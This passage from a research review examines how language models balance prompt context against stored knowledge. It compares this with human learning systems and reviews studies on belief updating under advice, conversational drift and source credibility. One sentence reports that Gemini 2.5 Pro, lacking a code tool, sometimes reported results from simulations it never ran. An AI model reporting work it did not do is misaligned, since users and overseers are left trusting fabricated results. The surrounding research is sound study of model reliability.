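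Training can also make a model rely more on context and less on its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, law, economics and psychology. Each training prompt included eight documents, and the researchers varied how many came from the question's field. Models trained with more of these documents did better when a document supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or misleading ones. If the prompt supplies useful information, storing it in the weights does less to reduce the training loss.

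They found a related effect when they trained smaller models on books. The models scored best on questions without supporting documents when trained on stretches of about 2,048 tokens, and scored worse when the stretches were longer. The short test questions differed more from the longer training texts, which may explain part of this decline.

High scores from small models can also be misleading. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained 75 transformers on documents in which the latest value of a fact was always the one stated least often. All scored at least 99.9 per cent. When they edited the documents to separate these two cues, models trained on the same kind of text often behaved differently, depending only on the random seed that set their starting weights and the order of the data. The training text reliably determined when a mechanism appeared, but not which cue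 it followed.

This is a particular concern for the model trained on biographies without wrong facts, where copying and recall gave the same answer whenever a fact was repeated. Its preference for the prompt could partly reflect how transformers learn, and another design might behave differently. The shift towards recall when 1 per cent of the facts were wrong is easier to trust, because recall then gave a lower loss than copying.

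### What instruction tuning changes

Later training can reverse this balance. Kim and colleagues compared the two language models with versions trained on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses. In Pythia-6.9B, stored answers fell from 87 to 18 per cent of conflicts, and answers from the prompt rose from 5 to 78 per cent. In Olmo-7B, stored answers fell from 55 to 21 per cent, and answers from the prompt rose from 39 to 72 per cent. The researchers attribute the shift to instruction data that encourages models to use the text they are given, but they did not test that explanation on these models.

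The mixed results across 31 models have already shown that such a shift is not inevitable. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) describes how the opposite can happen. If a model has already stored the answers in its instruction data, it can produce them without using the prompt, and training may reduce its attention to the prompt. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on many answers it had already stored made it rely more on stored knowledge. Examples that contradict its stored knowledge have the reverse effect. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the label "instruction tuning".

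Kim and colleagues tested this directly by training their small model for 500 more steps on documents about 1,000 people. A model that had learned from inconsistent documents relied less on stored facts after training on consistent ones. A model that had always followed the prompt relied more on stored facts after training on inconsistent documents, especially facts it knew well. They suggest using noisier examples for a model that will search the web, and cleaner ones for a model that will read a carefully maintained medical database. But a web search returns good and bad pages together, and training on noisier examples would make the model rely less on both.

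### Should training text be less clean?

Kim and colleagues warn that removing too many duplicates from training text, or evening out how often facts appear, could damage a model's ability to combine knowledge from its weights and its context. Their results only partly support this concern. In their experiment, the repetition that helped was a second, reworded mention of a fact in the same document. Deduplication mainly removes copied documents and long identical passages, so it could leave most such mentions in place. They also didn't train any model on deduplicated text.

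Developers have good reasons to remove repeated text from training data. *Merlin* (2026) summarises work by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines the harm from repeating whole documents during training, and notes that even heavily filtered collections retain near-duplicates and reworded templates. The harm depends on the kind of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating mathematics did fairly little harm, but models did much worse when Wikipedia text appeared more than twice in place of new text.

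Evening out how often each fact appears is closer to what the experiment tested. But skew also has drawbacks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that training data with many rare cases helps a model identify the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise less well when data is scarce.

The case for adding errors on purpose is even weaker. Real documents already contain mistakes and contradictions, and raising the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent made the small model use context less, even with skewed frequencies.

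Pythia's developers released versions trained on the original text and on a deduplicated copy, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the deduplicated text was shorter, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times and saw much of it twice. A better test would give each model the same amount of new text, with copied documents removed for one model and repeated facts within documents removed for another.

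## How far does the comparison between brain and transformer hold?

Brains and transformers both combine what they learned slowly with what they are taking in now. Many systems fit that description, so the comparison is useful only if it makes testable predictions. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) makes the strongest case that it does. The paper compares fast and slow learning in people with in-context and in-weight learning in transformers.

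### One network, two ways of learning

The best order for studying examples depends on the task. In the human experiment that Russin and colleagues set out to reproduce, people learned categories with a simple rule better, by 0.47 standard deviations, when they saw all the examples of one category before any of the other. For categories without a simple rule, people learned better when the examples were mixed, by 0.33 standard deviations. One explanation is that people have two learning systems, a fast one that looks for rules and a slow one that builds up associations. Russin and colleagues asked whether a single transformer could produce both effects.

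The 64 items varied on two features, comparable to the length and tilt of a line, with eight values each. The category depended either on one feature, such as short lines versus long ones, or on both, with a diagonal boundary between categories. The network received 32 items as examples, either in blocks or mixed, and was tested on the other 32. The two category types and two presentation orders gave four conditions.

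A network that learned only by changing its weights did better on both types of category when the items were mixed. When it was trained on category A and then category B, the weight changes for B overwrote much of what it had learned about A, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 small categorisation tasks with varying features and labels, so that it learned to work out a new rule from the examples in its prompt. With its weights frozen, it could solve new rule-based tasks, and it did better when the examples came in blocks, but it did poorly on the diagonal categories. When the researchers let the weights change too, the network had little left to learn on blocked, rule-based tasks. On the diagonal tasks it made many errors, which caused large weight changes, so it forgot category A when the items came in blocks and did better when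 they were mixed.

The training loss explains why success in context leaves the weights almost unchanged. If the network gives the right answer a probability of $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

If the examples in the prompt already raise $p$ to 0.99, the push on the score is 0.01. If they raise it only to 0.6, the push is 0.4, which is forty times as strong.

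All 12,000 of the network's practice tasks had simple rules and presented their examples in blocks, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this order produced the network's preference for blocks. The experiment therefore shows that one network can reproduce the human pattern, but it does not show that people acquire the pattern in the same way.

Their tests of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are useful evidence because nobody had trained these language models to learn better from blocks. The task came from another human study, in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and species the other. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to infer the rest. After studying in blocks, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 after studying in mixed order. Both language models also inferred the missing positions from nine examples in the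 prompt, and did better with blocks. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates.

These results weaken one argument for separate learning systems in people, since a single network can also learn in two ways that respond differently to the order of examples. But Russin and colleagues acknowledge that their network is unrealistically uniform. It can't explain why damage to one part of a rat's brain prevents habits but leaves planning intact.

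### Learning quickly and forgetting sooner

If a network changes its weights less when it can succeed by using the context, it should also remember less once the context is gone. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly hiding some of the study examples from the network's attention. The more they hid, the more slowly the network learned and the more errors it made, but it then remembered the answers better when they removed the prompt altogether.

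People show a similar trade-off between working memory, which holds a few things in mind, and slower reinforcement learning. In the usual model, both contribute to what a person expects. *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies* describes a prediction error that depends on a mixture of the two expectations, which we can write as

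$$\delta = r - \left[w\,Q_{\text{memory}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{slow}}\right].$$

Suppose someone has just learned which button earns a point. Working memory predicts the full point, while the slow system still predicts 0.1. If working memory has a weight of 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.91 and the next point produces an error of 0.09. If the person has too much else to remember and the weight falls to 0.3, the error is 0.63, so the slow system learns seven times as much from the same point.

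In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention*, Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues (2023) had 86 people learn which of three buttons went with each image. They learned between one and five images at a time and saw each one 15 times. Larger sets took longer to learn, but people remembered them better in a surprise test later. In the 77 people with usable recordings of electrical brain activity, a signal of reinforcement learning grew faster for larger sets. Images with a stronger signal were also easier to remember.

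Larger sets also leave longer gaps between repetitions of an image, and spacing out practice can improve memory by itself. The brain recordings provide some evidence that spacing isn't the whole explanation, because the signal predicted memory even after the researchers controlled for set size. But the signal did not predict how well people remembered which images had earned more reward. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, a brain-imaging study, also found that prediction-error signals in the striatum increased with working memory load.

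Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether the slow system learns from reward at all. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people doing this kind of task. Each image had two wrong buttons, and someone learning from reward should avoid the one they had already pressed more often. People did this with small sets of images, but not with sets of six in most of the experiments. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthens whichever button the person presses, right or wrong.

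That process can't find the right button alone. But if working memory leads someone to press the right button more often, the slow process strengthens that choice. If Collins is right, smaller reward errors can't be why easy learning fades. But her results don't rule out some reward learning, and she notes that earlier tests of what people remembered later fit the standard account.

A transformer's initial training is somewhat like this slow process, since it makes the next token in the training text more likely whether or not the text is true. But the size of each weight change still depends on the prediction error, so the trade-off in Russin and colleagues' network doesn't depend on how this debate about people turns out.

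### Working memory or hippocampus?

Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory, which they link to activity in the prefrontal cortex. A rival comparison comes from the theory of complementary learning systems. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) summarises the theory, in which the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) gradually learns general knowledge, while the hippocampus (deeper in the brain) quickly stores individual experiences. The hippocampus keeps similar experiences apart, which reduces overwriting. It can also replay them later to train the neocortex, as mixed study trains a network.

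*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's weights to the neocortex, and its context to the hippocampus together with the brain's temporary workspace. Fine-tuning would then correspond to replay during sleep. The paper also cites work that found that transformer attention is mathematically equivalent to a prominent model of how the hippocampus and cortex interact.

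Neither comparison fits the prompt in every respect:

| | Working memory | Hippocampal memory | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds it | Ongoing activity | Changed connections between neurons | Activations, with the weights unchanged |
| How much it holds | A few items | Many experiences | Often a whole document or more |
| How long it lasts | Seconds, unless the person keeps it in mind | Up to years | Until the text leaves the context |

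Working memory is the better comparison for Russin and colleagues' retention test, because removing the prompt removes everything the network had not stored in its weights. The hippocampus is a better comparison when a model finds one detail in a long document. But unlike a person, a model can recall yesterday's conversation only if someone puts the text back in the prompt or trains the model on it.

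Researchers also disagree about what the weights correspond to in the brain. *Position* (2026) argues that they resemble implicit memory, the kind behind skills, more than a store of facts, because a network learns only from prediction errors. This argument is unconvincing, since people usually couldn't have predicted the new facts they learn either. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) compares the whole transformer to the hippocampus, because both link items and predict sequences. A transformer has so many possible matches in the brain that the choice of region does little to explain how a model weighs a prompt against a stored fact.

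### Is attention a gate?

Working memory has to hold useful information despite distractions, but also replace it when something better arrives. In one influential account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, solve this problem by acting as gates. An input gate controls what enters working memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored item affects the next response.

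Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, looked for similar gates in a two-layer transformer with no feed-forward layers. At each step, the network received a symbol, the label of one of two memory slots, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It had to determine whether the symbol matched the one already in that slot. If the instruction was to store, the new symbol then replaced the old one for later comparisons.

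An attention head compares a query vector $q$ at the current position with a key vector $k_i$ at each position it can read. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention to position $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}.$$

In the trained network, the keys acted as input gates and the queries as output gates. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention and steps marked "ignore" only 0.4 per cent. When the researchers replaced a stored step's keys with keys from a version marked "ignore", attention moved away from that step every time. Changing the slot in the query made the network look up the symbol in the other slot.

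The model could also do well without gating. The researchers trained 20 more copies, all of which scored at least 94 per cent on the task. Three of the five copies with perfect task scores passed both tests for gating early in training, but many of the others failed, with scores as low as 49 per cent.

Attention also differs from a gate that keeps information out of memory. An ignored symbol remains in the transformer's context, where another head could still read it. The attention weights must add up to 1, even if nothing in the context is useful. Two positions with scores of −10 and −12 receive 88 and 12 per cent of the attention, as they would with scores of 10 and 8. A head can learn to get around this by attending to a position that contributes almost nothing. *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025) describes experiments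 with a separate gate that can suppress whatever the model retrieves by multiplying it by a learned number.

Even a perfect gate of this kind would not determine what to believe. Traylor and colleagues' network received explicit instructions about what to store, and its task did not require it to judge whether a symbol came from a reliable source.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Habits differ in kind from stored facts. The devaluation test detects a habit by making an action's outcome less valuable and checking whether the action continues. When a model answers "Warsaw", there is no comparable outcome to devalue. Telling the model that Poland has moved its capital changes the fact, not the value of an outcome. Collins's results suggest that habits may depend less on reward than the standard theory says, but habits are still tendencies to act.

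Planning also depends on stored knowledge. A rat can avoid spoiled pellets only if it remembers that the lever produces them. Since a planner needs both long-term knowledge and information about the present situation, it's wrong to equate a model's weights with habit and its prompt with planning.

A rat's stored values can change with every press, but a language model in use normally keeps the same weights however often people correct it. Russin and colleagues' trade-off therefore applies during training, not during an ordinary conversation. Uzunoglu and colleagues' results are consistent with the trade-off, since models that trained with more useful documents did worse when they had to answer without any. But in Singh and colleagues' picture experiment, the model eventually relied on memorised labels even though copying from the context was always enough, so a small error slows learning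 in the weights without necessarily stopping it.

There is also no clear counterpart to an arbitrator that tracks each system's errors. Viejo, Girard and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive coordination of working-memory and reinforcement learning in non-human primates*, tested one on five monkeys that had to find which of four targets gave a reward. In one of their models, the weight on working memory changes after each outcome:

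$$w \leftarrow \frac{w\,p_{\text{memory}}}{w\,p_{\text{memory}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{slow}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the system gave to the outcome. If the weight starts at 0.5, and working memory gave the outcome a probability of 0.9 while the slow system gave it 0.3, the weight rises to 0.75. Researchers have not shown that a transformer keeps a score like this for its weights and its context. With frozen weights, it would have to keep the score in its activations, and users often don't say whether an answer was right.

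Effort may also affect the choice differently in brains and transformers. In another of Viejo and colleagues' models, the animal checks its memories one by one until it is sure enough to act, so remembering more takes longer. Combining working memory with slow learning explained the monkeys' behaviour better than either alone, but reaction-time patterns differed between monkeys. A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, so with the same prompt, recalling "Warsaw" takes as much computation as copying "London".

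Reasoning models are closer to human planning in this respect because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and each extra step takes time and computation. Deciding to think for longer could therefore involve a trade-off between effort and accuracy, even though choosing between recall and copying within one step does not.

### Which predictions have evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the parts of the comparison that concern learning, and much weaker for arbitration:

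| Prediction | People and animals | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks help with simple rules, and mixed examples help without them | Yes, with modest effects | Yes, in small networks |
| Mixed examples help people learn the rotated animal grid | Not tested in the original study | Yes, in small networks |
| Relying less on fast learning improves later memory | Yes | Yes, in small networks |
| The source with fewer recent errors gains influence | Fits people's choices and brain scans | No demonstrated equivalent |
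| Higher stakes lead to more planning when planning pays | Yes | No clear equivalent within one forward pass |

The rotated grid is a useful test because the prediction came from network results before anyone had checked it in people. If people learn the rotated grid better in blocks, that would count against Russin and colleagues' account. A result in the predicted direction would support the account, but it wouldn't show whether people learn simple rules better in blocks because of how their brains are built or because of what they have experienced.

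Russin and colleagues didn't fine-tune the two large language models because it was too expensive, so those tests covered only learning from the prompt. A fuller test would train copies of a model on the same new facts, but include the answers in the prompt for only some copies. If the trade-off holds, those copies should remember fewer of the answers once the prompt is removed.

Testing for an arbitrator would require a different experiment. Researchers could give a model a series of predictions from one source, followed by the outcomes, and vary only how often the source was right. They would then need to find an internal signal that tracks the source's errors, and show that changing this signal alters how much the model relies on the source's next prediction.

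## Do language models change their minds as far as the evidence warrants?

Suppose a language model is 80 per cent confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time prefers the other. If the model's answer is right, the adviser had a 30 per cent chance of disagreeing, and if it is wrong, a 70 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the model's answer become

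$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{12}{7},$$

a probability of about 63 per cent. The model should be less sure of its answer but keep it.

Real models can move much further. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that opposing advice lowered the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example, a fall of that size would take the model from 80 to about 37 per cent and reverse its choice. (The 2.58 is an average over trials that started from many levels of confidence, so this is only an illustration.)

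### An adviser on the latitude of cities

Each question in the experiment named a city and offered two latitudes. After the model chose one, a second prompt introduced another language model as an adviser and gave its accuracy and its answer. The first model then made a final choice. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its accuracy at six levels from 50 to 100 per cent, and make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left the first model's original answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

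The researchers hid the model's first answer from it, so they had a record of its confidence before the advice even though the model had no memory of its choice. This isn't possible with people. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the two options and rescaled it to roughly match accuracy on a separate set of questions.

With the first answer hidden, supporting advice raised Gemma's confidence by about 1.1 times the ideal amount, so only opposing advice had far too much effect. The ratio of actual to ideal change was 3.40 for opposing advice and 1.26 for supporting advice in the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 in GPT-4o.

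Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change it. Across all types of advice, Gemma 12B changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed a similar drop, from 42.6 to 18.1 per cent.

Three further experiments narrow down the cause. When the researchers replaced the model's first answer to an easy question with a wrong one, the model usually corrected the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying. The effect was just as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so text in the prompt wasn't simply overriding stored knowledge. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

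### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Seeing its first answer makes a model more confident in it, and opposing advice makes the model less confident, so one model can make both errors in the same conversation. The table shows, in percentage points, how far Gemma 12B's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
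| Supporting | +5 | +9 |
| Opposing | −30 | +9 |

The +9 at the bottom right is small because two larger errors partly cancel. In Gemma 27B they cancel almost exactly, leaving an error of less than 1 point. A developer who removed only a model's bias toward its own answers could therefore make its response to criticism worse. In GPT-4o, the advice had the stronger effect, and confidence ended 25 points too low even with the first answer visible.

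Gemma also almost always switched when its confidence was below a certain threshold and almost never when it was above. With two options, an ideal observer should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the thresholds for advisers who were right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time should be 50, 60 and 70 per cent. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's thresholds were 77, 92 and 96 per cent. The 77 per cent threshold is the clearest mistake, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information.

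Kumaran and colleagues call the drop in switching around these points cliff-like, although their fitted slopes show it spread over roughly 15 to 25 points of confidence. Even so, a fairly small difference in confidence can determine whether the model keeps its answer or switches. A model tested only on facts it knows very well could therefore look stubborn, even if it would readily switch on slightly less familiar ones.

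### Too much weight on advice, or too little on the first answer?

A model can move too far even if it judges the adviser correctly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models in more than ten million trials and described their answers with a sum of log odds:

$$\text{final log odds} = w \times \text{prior log odds} + \text{pull of the evidence}.$$

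An ideal observer has a prior weight $w$ of 1. In the nine models where it was measured on arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, the model in the opening example would become only 43 per cent confident in its answer and would switch, even though it gave the adviser the right weight.

This formula also suggests another explanation for the difference between opposing and supporting advice. A model that starts at 80 per cent confidence has more room to fall than to rise. If it gave all advice twice the weight it deserved, it would move 2.2 times as far as it should after opposing advice, but only 1.5 times as far after supporting advice. With a prior weight of 0.65 and an advice weight of 1.7, the ratios would be about 2.6 and 1.1, much like Gemma's. Gemma may therefore not be especially sensitive to contradiction. However, its confidence was almost ideal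 when the adviser gave no answer, so this explanation works only if receiving advice makes the model discount its prior.

Kawada and Kellis found a more serious failure on logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a wrong answer in a separate check still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. A better estimate of the adviser's accuracy wouldn't fix this, because these models could already tell that the answer was wrong.

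Some tests find that models move too far, but *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that all the pretrained models it tested changed their probabilities too little, although larger ones came closer to Bayes' rule. None of these models had post-training, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback might make models too deferential. That would fit the difference between the two studies, but they also used different tasks.

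### Do the two biases persist in newer models?

Models still seem to be attached to their earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. Across six recent open-weight models, confidence was up to 26 per cent higher when the answer was the model's own. The low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured suggest that models also still give up their answers too easily, though Kawada and Kellis didn't repeat the two-turn test.

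Newer models can nevertheless apply Bayes' rule very well when they have the numbers and time to reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and enough information to calculate how likely each experimental result was for each class. Without reasoning, all five models gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an ideal observer that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three newer models calculated nearly exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal observer.

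A harder version of the task required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it matched the ideal observer. Filbry and colleagues used no special training in Bayesian updating, so some of the earlier failures may have come from making models answer immediately.

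But these tests don't show that reasoning removes either bias, because the prompt supplied the prior and no adviser challenged an answer the model had already given. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning versions in four model families, using short scenarios designed to produce cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased in any family, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Models that can do the calculation may not use it when a question doesn't look like a probability problem.

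### How much evidence stands behind an answer?

A probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Suppose two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. If one sees one head in two tosses and the other sees twenty in forty, both should give heads a probability of 0.5. But if the next toss is heads, the first should move to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

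In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight language models give an existing belief when new evidence arrives. They showed each model 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then gave it new tosses and calculated how many observations its earlier belief counted as. An ideal observer would treat both the list and the summary as 64 observations. The nine open-weight models tested, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, treated the list as 20 to 53 observations and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

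Suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads, and 12 of the next 16 are. A model's probability of heads should rise from 0.5 to 0.55. Starting from the same 0.5, a model that treated the summary of the 64 tosses as 9 observations would rise to 0.65, and one that treated it as 151 would rise only to 0.52.

The models did much better when they first wrote down the counts in their reasoning. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form, although the answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and have to work out the weight of that evidence again from the text. Results with steering vectors fit this account. A steering vector could give a model the same prediction as a list of tosses, but in two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid the vector's effect,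 while a neutral passage of the same length did not.

### Confident answers that give way

In Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Illusions of Confidence*, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts at each. Developers often take such consistency as a sign that a model knows a fact. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 per cent.

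Changing an answer in these tests isn't always a mistake, because disagreement from several independent people can be good evidence. But some of the tests gave the model no reason to switch, because they used true statements about a different person or thing without any claim that this was the answer to the question.

Xu and colleagues found a better guide to which answers would survive. They asked questions about related facts, and combined the results into a score:

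$$S = p_{\text{target}} \times \left(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_m\right)^{1/m},$$

where each $p$ is the proportion of correct answers to one question. A model might always name the right vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but get two of four related questions right only half the time. Its score would then be 0.71 instead of 1.

They compared the highest-scoring 35 per cent of facts with the lowest-scoring 35 per cent. The model had answered all of them with perfect consistency. Under pressure from other agents, the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 11.3 points of accuracy on the high-scoring facts and 22.6 on the low-scoring ones. The score is therefore useful for comparing facts, but the model can still abandon a correct answer that has a high score. The score may also partly reflect how often a subject appears in the training text, since a model is likely to know more related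 facts about a common subject.

### Beliefs that drift over a long conversation

A model's answers can change without any single persuasive message. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered the same question before and after another task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 per cent. Reading long political texts changed 27.2 per cent of Grok 4's answers to survey questions.

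Most moral and political questions have no ideal observer, so these figures don't show how much of the change was unwarranted. A good argument should sometimes change an answer. To test whether relevant arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question. On conservative texts, Grok's answers still changed 83 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when it read the full text. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text mattered more than particular information. This is plausible, but the texts could be as long as 80,000 words, and selecting sentences by similarity can miss an argument that bears on the question indirectly.

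A model's own output can also shift its beliefs. Suppose it predicts a coin toss, generates an outcome from that prediction and then reads the outcome as if it were an observation. It has learned nothing about the coin, so its probability of heads, $p$, should stay the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = p_{\text{now}}.$$

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which modern language models violate this condition.

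Drift can be hard to notice. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model's internal choice can shift to another object that fits all the earlier answers, so the conversation still looks consistent.

### Do these numbers measure belief?

Kumaran and colleagues' ideal observer assumes the adviser's stated accuracy is correct, but a model could reasonably give it less weight. The prompt also said the adviser had trained on the same data, so the two models might make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would make the excessive response to disagreement harder to defend. In the opening example, two independent models would both be right on 56 per cent of such questions. If shared training raised this to 65 per cent, confidence after a disagreement should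 fall only to 75 per cent rather than 63.

Token probabilities may also be a poor measure of belief, but some of the results don't depend on them. Counts of final choices are enough to show that the model changed its mind less often when it saw its own answer, and that it tended to follow an adviser whose stated accuracy was no better than chance, although finding the exact switching point does require a measure of confidence.

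A model's stated confidence can be a worse guide to whether its answer is right than its token probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, the ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Rescaled token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness.

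Different measures of a model's beliefs can disagree. In the coin experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for the next toss closely followed a list of earlier tosses and was barely affected by a stated probability of heads. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the stated probability had a large effect and the list had very little. Neither answer alone is the model's belief, so *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks stated probabilities against what models go on to do. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent of its stated positions but 40 per cent of its actions.

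## Do language models trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones?

A claim from a civil registry should change a model's answer more than the same claim from an anonymous account. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2026. One found that models preferred reliable sources, but that repetition could overturn this preference. Another found almost no preference for reliable sources, and the third found that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the groups told the models about the source.

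### Invented sources and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on invented facts, so that no stored answer could interfere. Each prompt showed two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the versions. The tables were attributed to invented sources, so one might come from a government agency and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

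The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's choice:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

If a model chooses table A's version half the time without sources and 70 per cent of the time with them, its preference for A's source is 20 percentage points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

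This ranking is a reasonable first guess, since a registry is more likely than a stranger to have someone's date of birth right, but it can't suit every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' claim appeared:

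| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table naming two different users | 6 points |

The models stayed with the government agency when the social media claim appeared in one table, but every model switched to that claim when it appeared in two, even when both tables came from the same user.

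By Bayes' rule, repeating a user's claim adds evidence only if the repetition comes from a second, independent user. Suppose the agency is right 80 per cent of the time and each user 60 per cent. The agency's claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 4. One user's opposing claim multiplies the odds against the agency by 1.5, and the same claim from two independent users multiplies them by 2.25, so the agency should win in every row of the table. The models responded to the number of copies much more than to the number of users.

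Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33 to 7 points in conflicts between government and social media, even though it included neither kind of source.

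### Real news outlets

A model usually has its own answer to a question and must judge for itself how reliable a source is. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 132 real news outlets. The 13 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and completed nearly 670,000 trials. Every question had a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973.

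After the model answered, the researchers sent a second message that attributed a number to one of the outlets and asked, "What do you think now?" The number was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The researchers chose equal numbers of outlets for each combination of reliability (high or low) and popularity (three levels) to separate the two effects.

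The size of the models' updates had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with an outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the question and the degree of distortion were the same, the more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

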